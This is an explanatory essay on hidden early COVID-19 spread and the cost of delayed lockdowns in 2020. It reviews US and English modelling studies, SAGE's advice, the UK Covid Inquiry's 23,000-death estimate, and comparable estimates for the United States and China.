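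The same study estimated that testing found fewer than 10% of local symptomatic infections for about a month, with a low of 1.5% on 24 February. It also estimated that infections up to 12 March would cause another 827 deaths, 21 times the number reported by then.

In *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021) estimated that the United States had detected 9 in every 1,000 infections by 8 March (90% interval 1 to 35) and 17 in 1,000 by 14 March (2 to 55). They used a global model of air travel and commuting between some 3,200 areas, first calibrated to the cases that travellers had carried out of China by 21 January. The medians from Perkins and colleagues imply a similar figure of 14 in 1,000 on 12 March. The agreement gives some support to both estimates, since Perkins and colleagues relied on American deaths and Davis, Chinazzi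 and colleagues on the early pattern of international travel.

Davis and colleagues also estimated when each state first had ten new local infections a day. The median estimate was the week of 19 January for California and the week of 2 February for New York. These are estimates of what was likely given travel patterns, and no one has found that many actual cases from January. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States*, a CDC review by Jorden, Rudman and colleagues (2020), points to a smaller early epidemic.

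A simpler calculation shows where the gap comes from. Testing never finds some infections, and it takes time to report the ones it does find. Let C be the number of cases reported so far, a the ascertainment (the share of infections that testing eventually detects), L the average lag in days from infection to report, and D the doubling time. Then C/a is the number of infections that had occurred by L days ago, and that number has since grown by the delay factor for the lag:

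infections so far = (C/a) × 2^(L/D)

For 12 March, C is 1,514. Perkins and colleagues estimated that testing was detecting 17.6% of symptomatic infections by then, and assumed that 43% of infected people had no symptoms. If nobody without symptoms got a test, a is about 10%. Symptoms began about 5 days after infection and the report came about 6 days after that, so L is 11 days. The calculation then goes as follows:

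1. Dividing 1,514 by 0.10 gives about 15,100 infections by 1 March.
2. In 11 days, infections that double every 3.4 days grow 9.4-fold.
3. The total by 12 March is therefore about 143,000, or 94 infections for every reported case.

Reporting lags vary from person to person, just as the times from infection to death do, and allowing for this lowers the growth factor to about 7 and the total to about 108,000. That is almost exactly the median from Perkins and colleagues, but it does not independently confirm their estimate, because most of the inputs are theirs.

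The gap widens as growth quickens, even if testing is no worse. This table keeps the same count, ascertainment and 11-day lag:

| Doubling time | Growth during the lag | Infections by 12 March | Infections per reported case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.0-fold | 45,000 | 30 |
| 4.6 days | 5.2-fold | 79,000 | 52 |
| 3.4 days | 9.4-fold | 143,000 | 94 |
| 2.6 days | 18.8-fold | 284,000 | 188 |

The last three rows cover the range that Bedford and colleagues found for Washington. If new infections had stopped, the ratio would have fallen to 10 once the reports caught up.

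### How wider testing exaggerates growth

The same counts can also make an epidemic seem to grow faster than it does, because reported cases depend on both the number of infections and the share that testing detects. If both double, reported cases quadruple. Perkins and colleagues found that their estimates of detection rose almost exactly in step with the number of tests from late February to 12 March.

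On the central estimates from Davis and colleagues, the share of infections detected rose 1.9-fold between 8 and 14 March. If infections were doubling every 3.4 days, they grew 3.4-fold in those six days, but reported cases would have grown 6.4-fold, doubling every 2.2 days. Projecting that rate two weeks ahead would have given a 76-fold increase instead of a 17-fold one. Even with no growth in infections, reported cases would have doubled every 6.5 days.

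In mid-March, the reported case total was far too low, while its growth rate was probably too high. These errors did not usefully cancel out. An official who knew that testing was expanding could attribute the whole rise to testing and miss the real growth.

Changes in testing also distort comparisons over longer periods. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* estimates that by March 2021 the United States had confirmed one in every 2.3 infections. At that rate, a given number of infections produces about four times as many reported cases as at the 10% rate used above, so the first wave looks misleadingly small on a chart of cases.

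### Decisions in Washington, DC, and New York

On 26 February President Donald Trump said that the country's 15 cases would soon be down to nearly zero. Testing was then finding about one in 67 local symptomatic infections, by the median estimate of Perkins and colleagues. Federal policy had focused on China, restricting most foreign travellers from there since 2 February. About 40,000 American residents returned from China after that date, often with cursory screening. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, and the federal government issued guidelines on social distancing on 16 March.

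New York's main outbreak came from Europe. Worobey and colleagues estimate that the virus behind the city's largest cluster arrived around 12 February (3 to 22 February). For the next two weeks, a New Yorker who came back from Milan with a fever and a cough met the CDC's testing criteria only if they also had a known contact or a severe illness. The state got permission to use its own test on 29 February and announced its first case on 1 March. If Davis and colleagues are right that New York had ten infections a day in the week of 2 February, and these doubled every 3 to 5 days, there were between 300 and 3,000 new infections on the day the state announced that case.

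On 2 March the mayor, Bill de Blasio, encouraged New Yorkers to go on with their lives. The state limited large gatherings on 12 March, and the city closed its schools on 16 March. Because reports lagged infections by 11 days, the cases reported on 16 March mostly came from infections in the first week of the month. On 17 March de Blasio told residents to prepare for an order to stay at home, but the governor, Andrew Cuomo, rejected the idea. Cuomo's own order took effect five days later, on the evening of 22 March. At the earlier rate of growth, infections would have nearly tripled in that time, though closures and public caution had probably slowed the spread by then. Davis and colleagues estimate that 13.4% of the state's population (9.1% to 26.7%) had caught the virus by early July.

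### Acting on indirect signals

San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, declared a local emergency on 25 February, before the city had confirmed any cases among its residents. Santa Clara County started testing patients at four urgent care clinics on 5 March. Among those with respiratory symptoms who tested negative for flu, 11% had the coronavirus. San Francisco, Santa Clara and four neighbouring counties ordered residents to stay at home from 17 March, five days before New York did.

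Some indirect signals came too late to help. Silverman, Hupert and Washburne (2020), in *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2*, found a surge of flu-like illness in March that flu could not explain, but the virus was already widespread by the time the surge stood out. The surge corresponded to more than 8.7 million infections in the three weeks from 8 March if a third of infected people saw a doctor, or 5.8 million if half did.

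In Washington State, the genome sequenced on 29 February changed policy more than any case count did. The governor declared an emergency that day, and by 4 March Seattle's health department was recommending that people work from home if they could. Worobey and colleagues think this early response explains much of the state's success compared with New York. Washington's stay-at-home order came a day after New York's, so any advantage came from earlier advice, closures and voluntary distancing. New York City is also far denser, and travellers from Europe brought the virus there many times. The comparison therefore can't show how many lives a faster response would have saved, which researchers at Columbia University later tried to estimate with a model. But Seattle's officials acted on one genome that suggested weeks of hidden spread, and they were right about the spread, though the theory about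 the first patient was probably wrong.

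## England, March 2020: the case for waiting and how it collapsed

The British government, like the American one, tested too few people in February 2020 to see how far the virus had spread. But it also had a considered argument for waiting. Its advisers expected an epidemic they could slow but not stop, and they thought restrictions would do the most good if they began shortly before the peak. They abandoned this plan in mid-March, when they realised that the epidemic was further along than they had assumed and that hospitals could not cope even with a flattened peak.

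Most of the advice came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer. A group of modellers (SPI-M) and one of behavioural scientists (SPI-B) reported to it. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policy, but all four governments drew on SAGE's advice and locked down together.

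### What ministers heard in February

Whitty first briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, on 4 February. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Whitty (2023) recalls telling him a pandemic had a reasonable chance of killing between 100,000 and 300,000 people in the UK. Officials were planning for a worse case of 820,000 deaths, a figure they took from the pandemic flu plan. Whitty thought Johnson understood the advice, but had "no way of telling whether he believed it".

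By early February Ferguson's team at Imperial College had also estimated that about 1% of infected people would die. SAGE took about three weeks to accept that figure for planning, and another week or more to sign it off. On 27 February its "reasonable worst case" was that 80% of the population would catch the virus and 1% of those would die, or more than 500,000 people. Ferguson regarded 1% as the likely value, and he suspects that calling it a worst case encouraged officials to expect something milder.

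The advisers also disagreed about whether the virus was already spreading in the country. On 21 February, when the UK had nine confirmed cases, Ferguson urged Whitty and Vallance to prepare for local transmission. Whitty thought it too early to declare that containment had failed, partly because doing so would affect other countries' efforts. On 27 February Ferguson put the chance that transmission was established at over 95%. The UK identified its first case with no link to foreign travel the next day, when it had 20 confirmed cases and no deaths.

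According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, Johnson did not chair any meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, that month, and the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term school holiday. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice (2023) quote Johnson's statement to the Inquiry, in which he accepted that "we were far too complacent" in January and February.

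### The doubling time and the distance behind Italy

SAGE's estimate of the doubling time was more accurate in January than in the middle of March. Whitty's statement includes the successive figures:

| Date in 2020 | Doubling time in SAGE's papers or minutes |
|---|---|
| 28 January | 3 to 4 days |
| 3 February | 4 to 5 days |
| 27 February | 4 to 5 days, for China |
| 4 March | 4.6 days, assumed for the UK |
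| 16 March | perhaps 5 to 6 days, for UK cases |
| 23 March | 3 to 4 days, for UK intensive care patients |

On 10 March SAGE thought the UK had 5,000 to 10,000 cases. Starting from the midpoint of 7,500, an epidemic that doubles every 5.5 days reaches about 44,000 cases in two weeks, and one that doubles every 3.5 days reaches 120,000.

Vallance later told MPs that the advice changed because the epidemic turned out to be doubling every three days "instead of six or seven days" (evidence quoted on the blog julesandjames, 2023). He said the modellers noticed this in the middle of March. SAGE's figures fit that account only loosely, since it was still using a doubling time of 5 to 6 days on 16 March, the day the government asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. The modellers may have known about the faster growth before it was recorded in the minutes, or the decision may have been driven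 more by the size of the epidemic and fears for the hospitals.

The doubling time also affected how far behind Italy the UK seemed to be. On 10 March SAGE put the gap at four to five weeks. By 9 March Italy had reported 463 deaths and the UK three, a difference of just over seven doublings. If each doubling took 4.6 days, the UK was 33 days behind, in line with SAGE's estimate, but if each took 3 days, it was 22 days behind. Both figures are rough because the UK had reported only three deaths. By 17 March the UK had reported 71 deaths, a total Italy had passed around 3 March, so the gap by then was about two weeks.

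Poor surveillance made these errors hard to spot. Until March, the UK mostly tested people with symptoms who had come from places on an official list, and Ferguson says the list always lagged behind the virus. When a few intensive care units and family doctors began testing patients without that restriction, they found community transmission within days. Hospital data took another 5 to 7 days to reach the modellers. An epidemic that doubles every 3 to 4 days grows 2.4-fold to 5-fold in that time.

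Travellers from Italy, Spain and France brought the virus to many parts of the UK from mid-February, so there was no single early outbreak, like Codogno's in Italy, to alert the rest of the country. Whitty thinks the virus's arrival in many places at once made the UK's first wave faster than those in countries where it spread outwards from one region. Nobody in the government recognised this pattern at the time.

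On 13 March officials stopped testing people in the community so that hospital patients, health workers and people in suspected clusters could get results sooner. With so few tests available, this was a defensible way to ration them. But it left the government relying on hospital admissions, which reflect infections from a week or more earlier. Whitty calls the lack of testing the biggest limit on surveillance in these months and considers the failure to scale it up one of the main lessons.

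### Why the advisers wanted to wait

British pandemic plans had never included holding R below 1 for months. Ferguson, who had worked on such plans for two decades, can't recall discussing that option with policymakers in Britain or the United States before 2020, except as a way to stop an outbreak at its source. The plans aimed to reduce and delay the peak while life went on as normally as possible. The government's action plan of 3 March had the same aim once containment failed.

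The reasoning depended on what would happen when restrictions ended. On 25 February, Ferguson's team gave SAGE a paper showing that strong combinations of measures might bring R below 1, but that a second peak would follow in late 2020 after the measures ended. Measures that were too effective would "merely push all transmission to the period after they are lifted". Ferguson remembers Whitty responding immediately that an autumn or winter peak could be worse, because hospitals would also be treating flu and other seasonal illness. For the next two weeks, SAGE asked the modellers to focus on options that would flatten the peak without causing a second one.

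A planner with this aim had a mathematical reason to hold measures back. SAGE assumed an R of 2.4, which immunity alone brings down to 1 once 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, of people are immune. An unchecked epidemic continues past that point because so many people are already infectious, and in the simplest model it eventually infects 88% of the population. A temporary restriction can prevent much of this excess if it slows the epidemic as it approaches 58%. After a restriction that comes much earlier and lasts only three months, the epidemic starts again almost from the beginning.

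In Ferguson's account, the best time to start a short programme of mitigation is fairly late, preferably a month or so before the peak. Suppression, by contrast, always works better if it starts earlier. Ferguson says all of SAGE's discussion of timing before 13 March was about mitigation.

There were also good reasons not to impose restrictions before they were needed. Whitty distinguished four ways in which the pandemic could kill people. The virus could kill them directly, or they could die of something treatable because hospitals were full. Restrictions would reduce both kinds of death, but they would increase deaths from delayed care and isolation and, over a longer period, from poverty. Restrictions did harm from the first day, so imposing them while few people were infected seemed to bring the full harm for little benefit.

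The case was coherent, and its advocates were right that the virus would return. But even with mitigation, if 58% of 67 million people had caught the virus and 1% of those infected had died, the toll would have been about 390,000, compared with about 590,000 in an unchecked epidemic. Protecting older people would have lowered the toll, if anyone could have done it effectively.

The prospect of a vaccine also weakened the case for waiting. Whitty says effective vaccines or drugs were initially expected to take over a year, and possibly many years. Ferguson remembers no serious discussion at SAGE of how soon a vaccine might arrive until late March or early April, which is surprising because the value of suppression depended so much on the timing. The UK began vaccinating in December 2020.

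Waiting for the right moment also required knowing how far away the peak was. If planners aimed to act a month before the peak but the epidemic was two weeks further along than they thought, they had already lost half that time. The plan also had to keep the peak within hospital capacity. On 3 March SAGE considered a summary of the modelling, which concluded that in the reasonable worst case, demand for beds would "still greatly exceed supply" under every option. The same objection ended the strategy ten days later.

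### What officials meant by herd immunity

Herd immunity is the protection a population has when so many people are immune that the virus can no longer spread widely. Officials began discussing it publicly in the second week of March. On 11 March David Halpern, who led the Behavioural Insights Team, a company part-owned by the government, told the BBC that vulnerable people might be "cocooned" until the rest of the population had acquired herd immunity. On 13 March Vallance said on BBC radio that one aim was "to build up some kind of herd immunity" while protecting those at most risk. Many listeners concluded that the government wanted people to catch the virus.

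Whitty denies that this was ever government policy, SAGE's advice or his own. He argues that nobody yet knew whether infection gave lasting immunity, and that reaching the threshold through infection would have caused a very large number of deaths. He also cites an email of 22 February in which he told Vallance that the key was to find the measures most likely to bring R below 1, which suggests he did not want infections to spread.

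There is little reason to doubt that account of his own aims. But the mitigation plans that SAGE was considering before 13 March did rely on people becoming immune through infection. The modellers were looking for temporary measures that would not lead to a second peak, and without a vaccine, only immunity from infection could prevent one. Three days after his email about bringing R below 1, Whitty warned SAGE that strong measures might push the epidemic into winter. The advisers wanted as few deaths as they thought possible, but they also expected most of the country to be infected.

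### Behavioural fatigue

Whitty also told a press conference in March that people might tire of restrictions if they began too early. Pagel recounts in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* that this idea became known as "behavioural fatigue" and that hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking what evidence supported it.

SPI-B had not advised the government to delay for this reason. The *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) of 13 March recorded some weak evidence that people find quarantine harder to comply with as it goes on, and no comparable evidence about social distancing. They added that this difficulty "should not be taken as a reason to delay implementation" when the epidemiology showed that action was needed.

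Whitty told the Inquiry that the remark was his most prominent communication error of the pandemic. He said it wrongly implied that the idea came from SPI-B and that fatigue was a major reason for caution, when fatigue had almost no bearing on the advice about when to start. The Inquiry also asked him about an email of 11 March in which he wrote that his main concern was "sustainability if we go too early". Whitty said he meant the many harms of long restrictions, including loneliness, lost income and lost schooling. He still thinks it was reasonable to plan for public support to weaken over a long pandemic.

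The government got behavioural advice from several places, which makes it difficult to trace the idea of behavioural fatigue any further. Halpern told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the early requests his team received came from multiple, changing sources, including the health secretary, Matt Hancock, and Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the Inquiry, gives behavioural fatigue as an example of advice for which nobody was clearly accountable (Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). After Johnson brought up the idea in his evidence, Halpern's organisation, the Behavioural Insights Team, published a response calling it "decision-making at odds with behavioural science".

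Later surveys gave limited support to the fear that people would tire of restrictions. Anna Petherick and colleagues analysed survey responses from 14 countries and found that physical distancing slipped modestly during 2020 while mask-wearing increased. In University College London's survey of British adults, reported compliance during the January 2021 lockdown was the highest since the previous April. People may exaggerate how well they follow rules, but these results don't suggest that the public would comply for only a few weeks or that the government needed to save restrictions for the peak.

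Pagel points out that SAGE itself did not recommend a lockdown until a few days, or at most a week, before it happened. She thinks the idea of fatigue probably delayed serious consideration of a lockdown, but that nobody can know whether better behavioural advice would have changed the date. That seems right, because the fear of a winter peak and the underestimate of the epidemic's size would have favoured waiting even if nobody had mentioned fatigue.

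### From 13 to 23 March

Some modellers were already uneasy. At SAGE on 5 March, Ferguson disagreed with the consensus that there were "no scientific grounds to move away from containment". On 10 March he asked the Downing Street officials present whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He then emailed one of them, Ben Warner, that the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation and decide mid-crisis that its consequences were unacceptable. But he did not strongly advise suppression before 13 March, because he doubted a country could sustain it until a vaccine arrived and believed scientists should not set policy.

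His colleague Steven Riley did argue for it. In a paper that SPI-M discussed on 11 March, Riley predicted that frightened people would cut their contacts once hospitals failed. He therefore expected a mitigated epidemic to last up to 18 months and kill between 400,000 and 1.7 million people. Ferguson thought some of the assumptions were hard to defend, but Riley had challenged the idea that mitigation would at least end the epidemic quickly.

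At a tense meeting on 13 March, SAGE's members learned that delays in the data had led them to underestimate the number of cases. Ferguson asked the National Health Service (NHS) representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, even with extra beds. They replied "No", which he had not heard them say at SAGE before.

The meeting's advice was less decisive. SAGE wanted household isolation as soon as practically possible, but saw "no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay" it as a way of managing the epidemic curve. Its members agreed unanimously that complete suppression would cause a second peak. They thought the UK might be further along the curve than expected, but on broadly the same path to the peak. They warned that the planned measures might not be enough for the NHS to cope. Jeremy Farrar, the director of the medical research charity Wellcome,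 complained that the minutes did not convey the urgency, and Vallance had them amended. SAGE had first recommended starting household isolation and distancing for vulnerable people "soon", and this was changed to "as soon as practical".

Vallance and Whitty briefed Johnson on 14 March, and senior ministers saw a comparison of mitigation and suppression the next day. On 16 March, with 1,544 confirmed cases and 55 deaths, the government asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, work from home if they could and stay away from pubs and restaurants. It also asked whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. These measures were advisory, but Whitty considers them a very major change of policy and the real start of the effort to reduce contacts.

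That afternoon Ferguson's team published its modelling as Report 9. Report 9 projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything and about 250,000 under the best mitigation it considered, with hospitals overwhelmed many times over. Ferguson believes the government had in effect chosen suppression the day before. By his account, the report was meant to explain that choice, though its publication also changed the wider debate.

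The strictest package modelled in the report fell short of a lockdown. It combined isolation of suspected cases and their households, closure of schools and universities, and large cuts in other contacts, which is close to what the government introduced between 16 and 20 March. But the team had tested values of R only up to 2.6, and it later estimated that R was between 2.8 and 3. At that level, restrictions had to block about two-thirds of transmission to stop growth, compared with 58% at the R of 2.4 that SAGE had assumed. Only the strictest package could be expected to block that much.

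The remaining measures followed within a week. SAGE had hoped to keep schools open, but by 18 March it had concluded that R was unlikely to fall reliably below 1 unless they closed. On 20 March Johnson ordered pubs, restaurants and gyms to shut. On 23 March SAGE reported that London's epidemic was one to two weeks ahead of the rest of the country's and that the city could run out of hospital capacity within 10 days. Many people had cut their contacts, but SAGE could not tell whether they had cut them enough.

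Any measure took two to three weeks to show its effect, so London's hospitals might already have been full by the time the government could tell whether the advice of 16 March had worked. On the evening of 23 March, Johnson told the country to stay at home. Infections may already have been falling, as Wood argues, but nobody could have seen it in the data available that day.

### The Inquiry's verdict

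Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, summed up the response of all four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". The governments knew the worst case and knew that their testing and tracing could not handle a pandemic, but they still did not speed up. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and it accepted an estimate that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. It rejected the claim that the lockdown itself was a mistake. Hallett wrote that by 23 March the governments had no choice left except to lock down, but only because of what they had done and failed to do before.

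She also found that if the measures of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or "conceivably" unnecessary, and there would at least have been time to find out whether the measures were working. Her caution is justified, because the results of measures started on 9 March would have become clear between 23 and 30 March. If they had failed, London's hospitals would still have been heading for overload around 2 April, and people already infected would have kept arriving for another week or more. The government would probably have had to start around the beginning of March to leave enough time to try milder measures first. The UK had 20 confirmed cases on 28 February and 163 on 6 March.

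Whitty defends the decisions with similar numbers. He agrees that, in hindsight, the restrictions should have come perhaps seven days sooner. But he doubts that ministers would have shut down most of social and economic life on the evidence of 163 cases, or even the 799 known on 13 March. He thinks the strategy was sound but the data were inadequate, and he does not think other countries at the same stage understood the virus any better. The Government Office for Science, which supports SAGE, told the Inquiry that the advisory system was "fit for purpose" and needed only refinement (GO-Science (2024)).

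Hallett accepts part of this. She praises the quality of SAGE's advice and criticises ministers for never giving it clear objectives. But the Inquiry found that Whitty was wrong not to abandon containment sooner. He had not wanted the UK to be the first country to do so and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization (Pym, BBC, *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*). Whitty has said that he and Vallance had no significant differences over policy in February. But Vallance recalled in oral evidence that Whitty worried more about the harm of acting too early, and said that on this occasion they should have moved sooner.

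The strongest point in the defence is that nobody in early March could have known how many infections there were, but the advisers knew their count was poor. In early February SAGE thought countries outside China were detecting perhaps one case in four, an estimate Ferguson now considers highly optimistic. A low count from a system that misses most cases is weak evidence that the virus is rare. By the first week of March, SAGE also had an estimate of the fatality rate, the news from Lombardy and a warning that hospitals could not cope under the options it was considering.

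Robert Evans, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has argued that demanding certainty ruled out early action. In an exponential epidemic, only a large number of cases would settle the matter, and by then it is too late to act early. Whitty's question about the 163 cases shows the difficulty. If ministers would not act on 163 cases, they were bound to act only after the number had multiplied.

A government that acts on weak evidence will sometimes be wrong, though. In July 2009 British officials were planning for up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu, and fewer than 500 people died. A lockdown that summer would have done great harm for very little benefit. But a government can prepare for a lockdown without imposing one, and the Inquiry found that none of the four UK governments had done so, or had worked out in advance how a lockdown might end. They could have prepared in February without knowing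 the doubling time, and doing so would have done little harm even if the virus had never taken hold.

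## What one week was worth: estimates for England, the United States and China

The Inquiry's figure of 23,000 deaths is the best-known estimate of the effect of a week's delay, but several research teams have made similar calculations. They estimate that acting one week sooner would have prevented roughly half to three-quarters of the first wave in England, the United States or China. All of these estimates are counterfactual, meaning they use a model to work out what would have happened if only the date of the measures had been different.

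### Moving the date in a model

Modellers first adjust how easily the virus spreads on each day in a model until it reproduces the recorded cases, hospital admissions or deaths. The resulting transmission rates might be high in early March, lower after the first official advice and lower again after lockdown. The modellers then shift these rates a week earlier, run the model again and compare the totals from the two runs.

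Researchers can check the fitted model against a great deal of data, but they have no observations of the scenario in which restrictions began a week earlier. A model could match every death in spring 2020 and still be wrong about how people would have behaved if the government had asked them to stay at home sooner.

In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) used a deliberately simple method for England. To avoid assumptions about R or how long people stay infectious, they worked directly with the growth in confirmed cases, mostly among hospital patients and health workers. Until about 20 to 23 March 2020, new cases multiplied by about 1.21 each day. The factor then fell to about 1.06, which they attributed to the advice to avoid contact. Around 3 to 7 April, it fell again to about 0.96, which they attributed to the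 lockdown. These dates reflect the usual lag between infection and testing.

Arnold and colleagues then moved both changes a week earlier and simulated each version of the epidemic 100,000 times. Confirmed cases by 1 June fell from 158,339 to 40,947, a reduction of 74%, and deaths fell by about 34,000. It took 35 days of lockdown, instead of 69, for new cases to fall to the level originally reached on 1 June. Moving the changes two weeks earlier reduced cases by 93%.

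The main results are easy to check by hand:

1. Moving both changes forward removes seven days of growth at 1.21 a day. Since 1.21^7 is about 3.8, the rest of the wave is 3.8 times smaller, a reduction of 74%.
2. At 0.96 a day, cases take about 33 days to fall 3.8-fold. The earlier lockdown starts from that lower level, so it needs about 36 days instead of 69.

The second result is less certain than the first. In the best-fitting versions of the model, the daily factor under lockdown was between 0.965 and 0.969, which gives 25 to 29 days by the same calculation. At 35 days, each day of delay added nearly five days of lockdown.

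The estimate for deaths is also less certain than the estimate for cases. Arnold and colleagues calculated deaths by multiplying confirmed cases by a fixed ratio, so their estimate of deaths fell by the same 74% as cases. They are more confident in their estimate of about 21,000 fewer hospital deaths, because care homes arguably had a separate epidemic. Care home staff lacked protective equipment, and hospitals were discharging patients into the homes. An earlier stay-at-home order would have done less about either problem.

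### Imperial's estimate and the Inquiry's 23,000

People were arguing about the delay before either English study came out. On 7 June 2020 John Edmunds, a modeller who sat on SAGE, said it had "cost a lot of lives", and Hancock replied that the government had taken the right decisions at the right time. Three days later Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that acting a week earlier might have halved deaths. In his witness statement Ferguson calls this estimate deliberately conservative, because his team thought infections had been doubling about every 4 days. With that doubling time, the delay factor implies a 70% reduction. The London Economic reported that, after Cummings told MPs in 2021 that tens of thousands had died unnecessarily, Ferguson estimated that an earlier lockdown could have saved 20,000 to 30,000 lives.

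The Inquiry's figure comes from a later and far more detailed model by Ferguson's team, described in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The team modelled England's seven health service regions separately and distinguished care homes and hospitals from the wider community. They fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, swab tests, surveys of social contacts, and antibodies in donated blood.

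They estimated that 48,600 people died in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. With a lockdown one week earlier, the estimate fell to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). With a lockdown one week later, it rose to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700). The earlier lockdown therefore reduced estimated deaths by 23,000, or 47%, which matches the Inquiry's figures to within one percentage point. Relative to 48,600 deaths, the interval for the earlier lockdown corresponds to a reduction of 21% to 67%.

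Moving the start of the lockdown by a week affected deaths far more than moving the end by a week. Knock and colleagues estimated that keeping the lockdown for two more weeks would have prevented 8,300 deaths by 2 December. Ending it two weeks sooner would have added 9,400, though the uncertainty interval runs from 6,300 fewer deaths to 26,800 more. Starting the lockdown another week later would have raised deaths by 117% in London, where the epidemic was about two weeks ahead, and by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire.

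Ferguson's statement applies the 48% to deaths up to the end of November, but the paper counts deaths only to 1 July. The paper's date must be the correct one for the 23,000 figure. England had reported more than 66,000 deaths by 2 December, and 48% of that would be nearly 32,000. To prevent that many deaths, the earlier lockdown would also have had to shrink the autumn wave, but in the model that wave grew slightly faster. The faster autumn growth also cannot explain a low figure for a period that ended in July.

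### Which measures moved

The Inquiry's executive summary attributed the 23,000 to a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March, but the modelled scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Ferguson confirmed this when the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, asked him about the scenario, according to Humpherson (2026), *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter from the watchdog's director general to the Inquiry. Humpherson acknowledged that the modelling paper had not made this explicit.

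In the scenario, ministers tell everyone to avoid unnecessary contact on 9 March, when the UK had 319 confirmed cases, and order a lockdown on 16 March. The benefit would have been smaller if they had done nothing new until 16 March and then gone straight to a lockdown. As a rough estimate from Arnold and colleagues' growth factors, moving only the lockdown a week earlier reduces total cases up to 1 June by about 40%, compared with 74% for moving both measures, because it removes a week of growth at a factor of 1.06 a day instead of 1.21. The proportions could be different in the Imperial model, but there too a lockdown on 16 March with no earlier advice would very probably have prevented fewer than 23,000 deaths.

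Humpherson also objected to the summary's claim that modelling had "established" the reduction. He thought this could mislead the public about how certain the finding was, though he did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about when the lockdown should have begun. Some news coverage had been just as definite, with the BBC reporting in *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* that the week's delay "led to 23,000 more deaths".

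In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted the criticism that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the main report said an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He also promised stricter checks on statistics in future summaries. But he said that Ferguson's clarification about the voluntary measures did not affect Hallett's finding, because she had based it on all the evidence and used the model only to illustrate it.

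That is a fair defence of the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many lives, but a weaker one for attributing the 23,000 figure to the lockdown alone. Hallett thinks earlier measures short of a lockdown might have made one unnecessary, so it matters how much of the benefit came from those measures and how much from the lockdown.

### Why the English estimates differ

Both English studies moved the advice and the lockdown together, so that choice can't explain why one found a 74% reduction and the other 47%. Part of the gap may come from testing. Arnold and colleagues assumed that hospital testing rules and capacity had stayed fairly stable, but according to Ferguson's statement, the UK went from an average of 1,956 tests a day in the week of 2 March to 5,255 a day the following week. The increase probably exaggerated growth only slightly, if at all. The daily growth factor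 of 1.21 means a doubling time of 3.6 days, and Ferguson's estimates of 3.7 to 4.2 days would still give a reduction of 68 to 73%.

Care homes may account for more of the gap. Knock and colleagues estimated that 28% of deaths up to 1 August happened there, and that residents' risk of infection kept rising after the lockdown began, in some regions until 20 April. When they halved contact between residents and the general population in the model, care home deaths hardly changed. If an earlier lockdown had prevented no care home deaths but 70% of all others, total deaths would have fallen by 50%. That assumption is extreme, because fewer infections in the community would have meant fewer outbreaks in care homes, but it shows how a separate epidemic among residents could lower the estimate.

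Even so, 47% looks low for an epidemic that was doubling every 4 days. The same model's estimate for a week's further delay, a 2.7-fold increase in deaths, is much closer to the 3.4-fold increase that the delay factor predicts. Arnold and colleagues cite two other simple models of the UK with results near their own. Dagpunar's found 72% fewer deaths, and Dropkin's found 30,000 fewer by 9 June. "About half" is therefore a cautious estimate of the share of deaths that would have been avoided if the government had brought all its measures forward by a week and people had responded as they later did.

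### The United States and China

Researchers at Columbia University modelled 3,142 American counties, linked by commuting and other travel. They estimated how transmission changed between 15 March and 3 May 2020, then simulated the same changes starting a week earlier, on 8 March. According to Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of their preprint, the simulation had 56.5% fewer reported infections by 3 May (95% interval 48.1% to 65.9%) and 54.0% fewer deaths (43.6% to 63.8%), a difference of about 35,000 deaths.

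The preprint's estimates for acting two weeks earlier differ between versions. Johns Hopkins cites 84% fewer cases and 83% fewer deaths, while Arnold and colleagues cite 89% fewer of both.

The preprint estimated that acting one week earlier would have prevented 86% of deaths in the New York area, a much larger share than nationally. The virus had been spreading faster around New York, and by early May R was well below 1 there but still close to 1 in Chicago and Los Angeles.

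The end date also lowers the national figure. On 3 May the virus was still killing well over a thousand Americans a day. If the whole epidemic had started to slow a week sooner, the count would have included an extra week of deaths after the slowdown began, offsetting some of the benefit. This effect is smaller where the epidemic is nearly over.

In China the first wave was almost over by the end of February, so an end date has less influence. Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton published a model of the country in *Nature* in 2020, using data from mobile phones to track travel between cities. They estimated the number of cases by 29 February if China had introduced all its measures on different dates:

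| Change in timing | Earlier action | Later action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 66% fewer cases | 3 times as many |
| 2 weeks | 86% fewer cases | 7 times as many |
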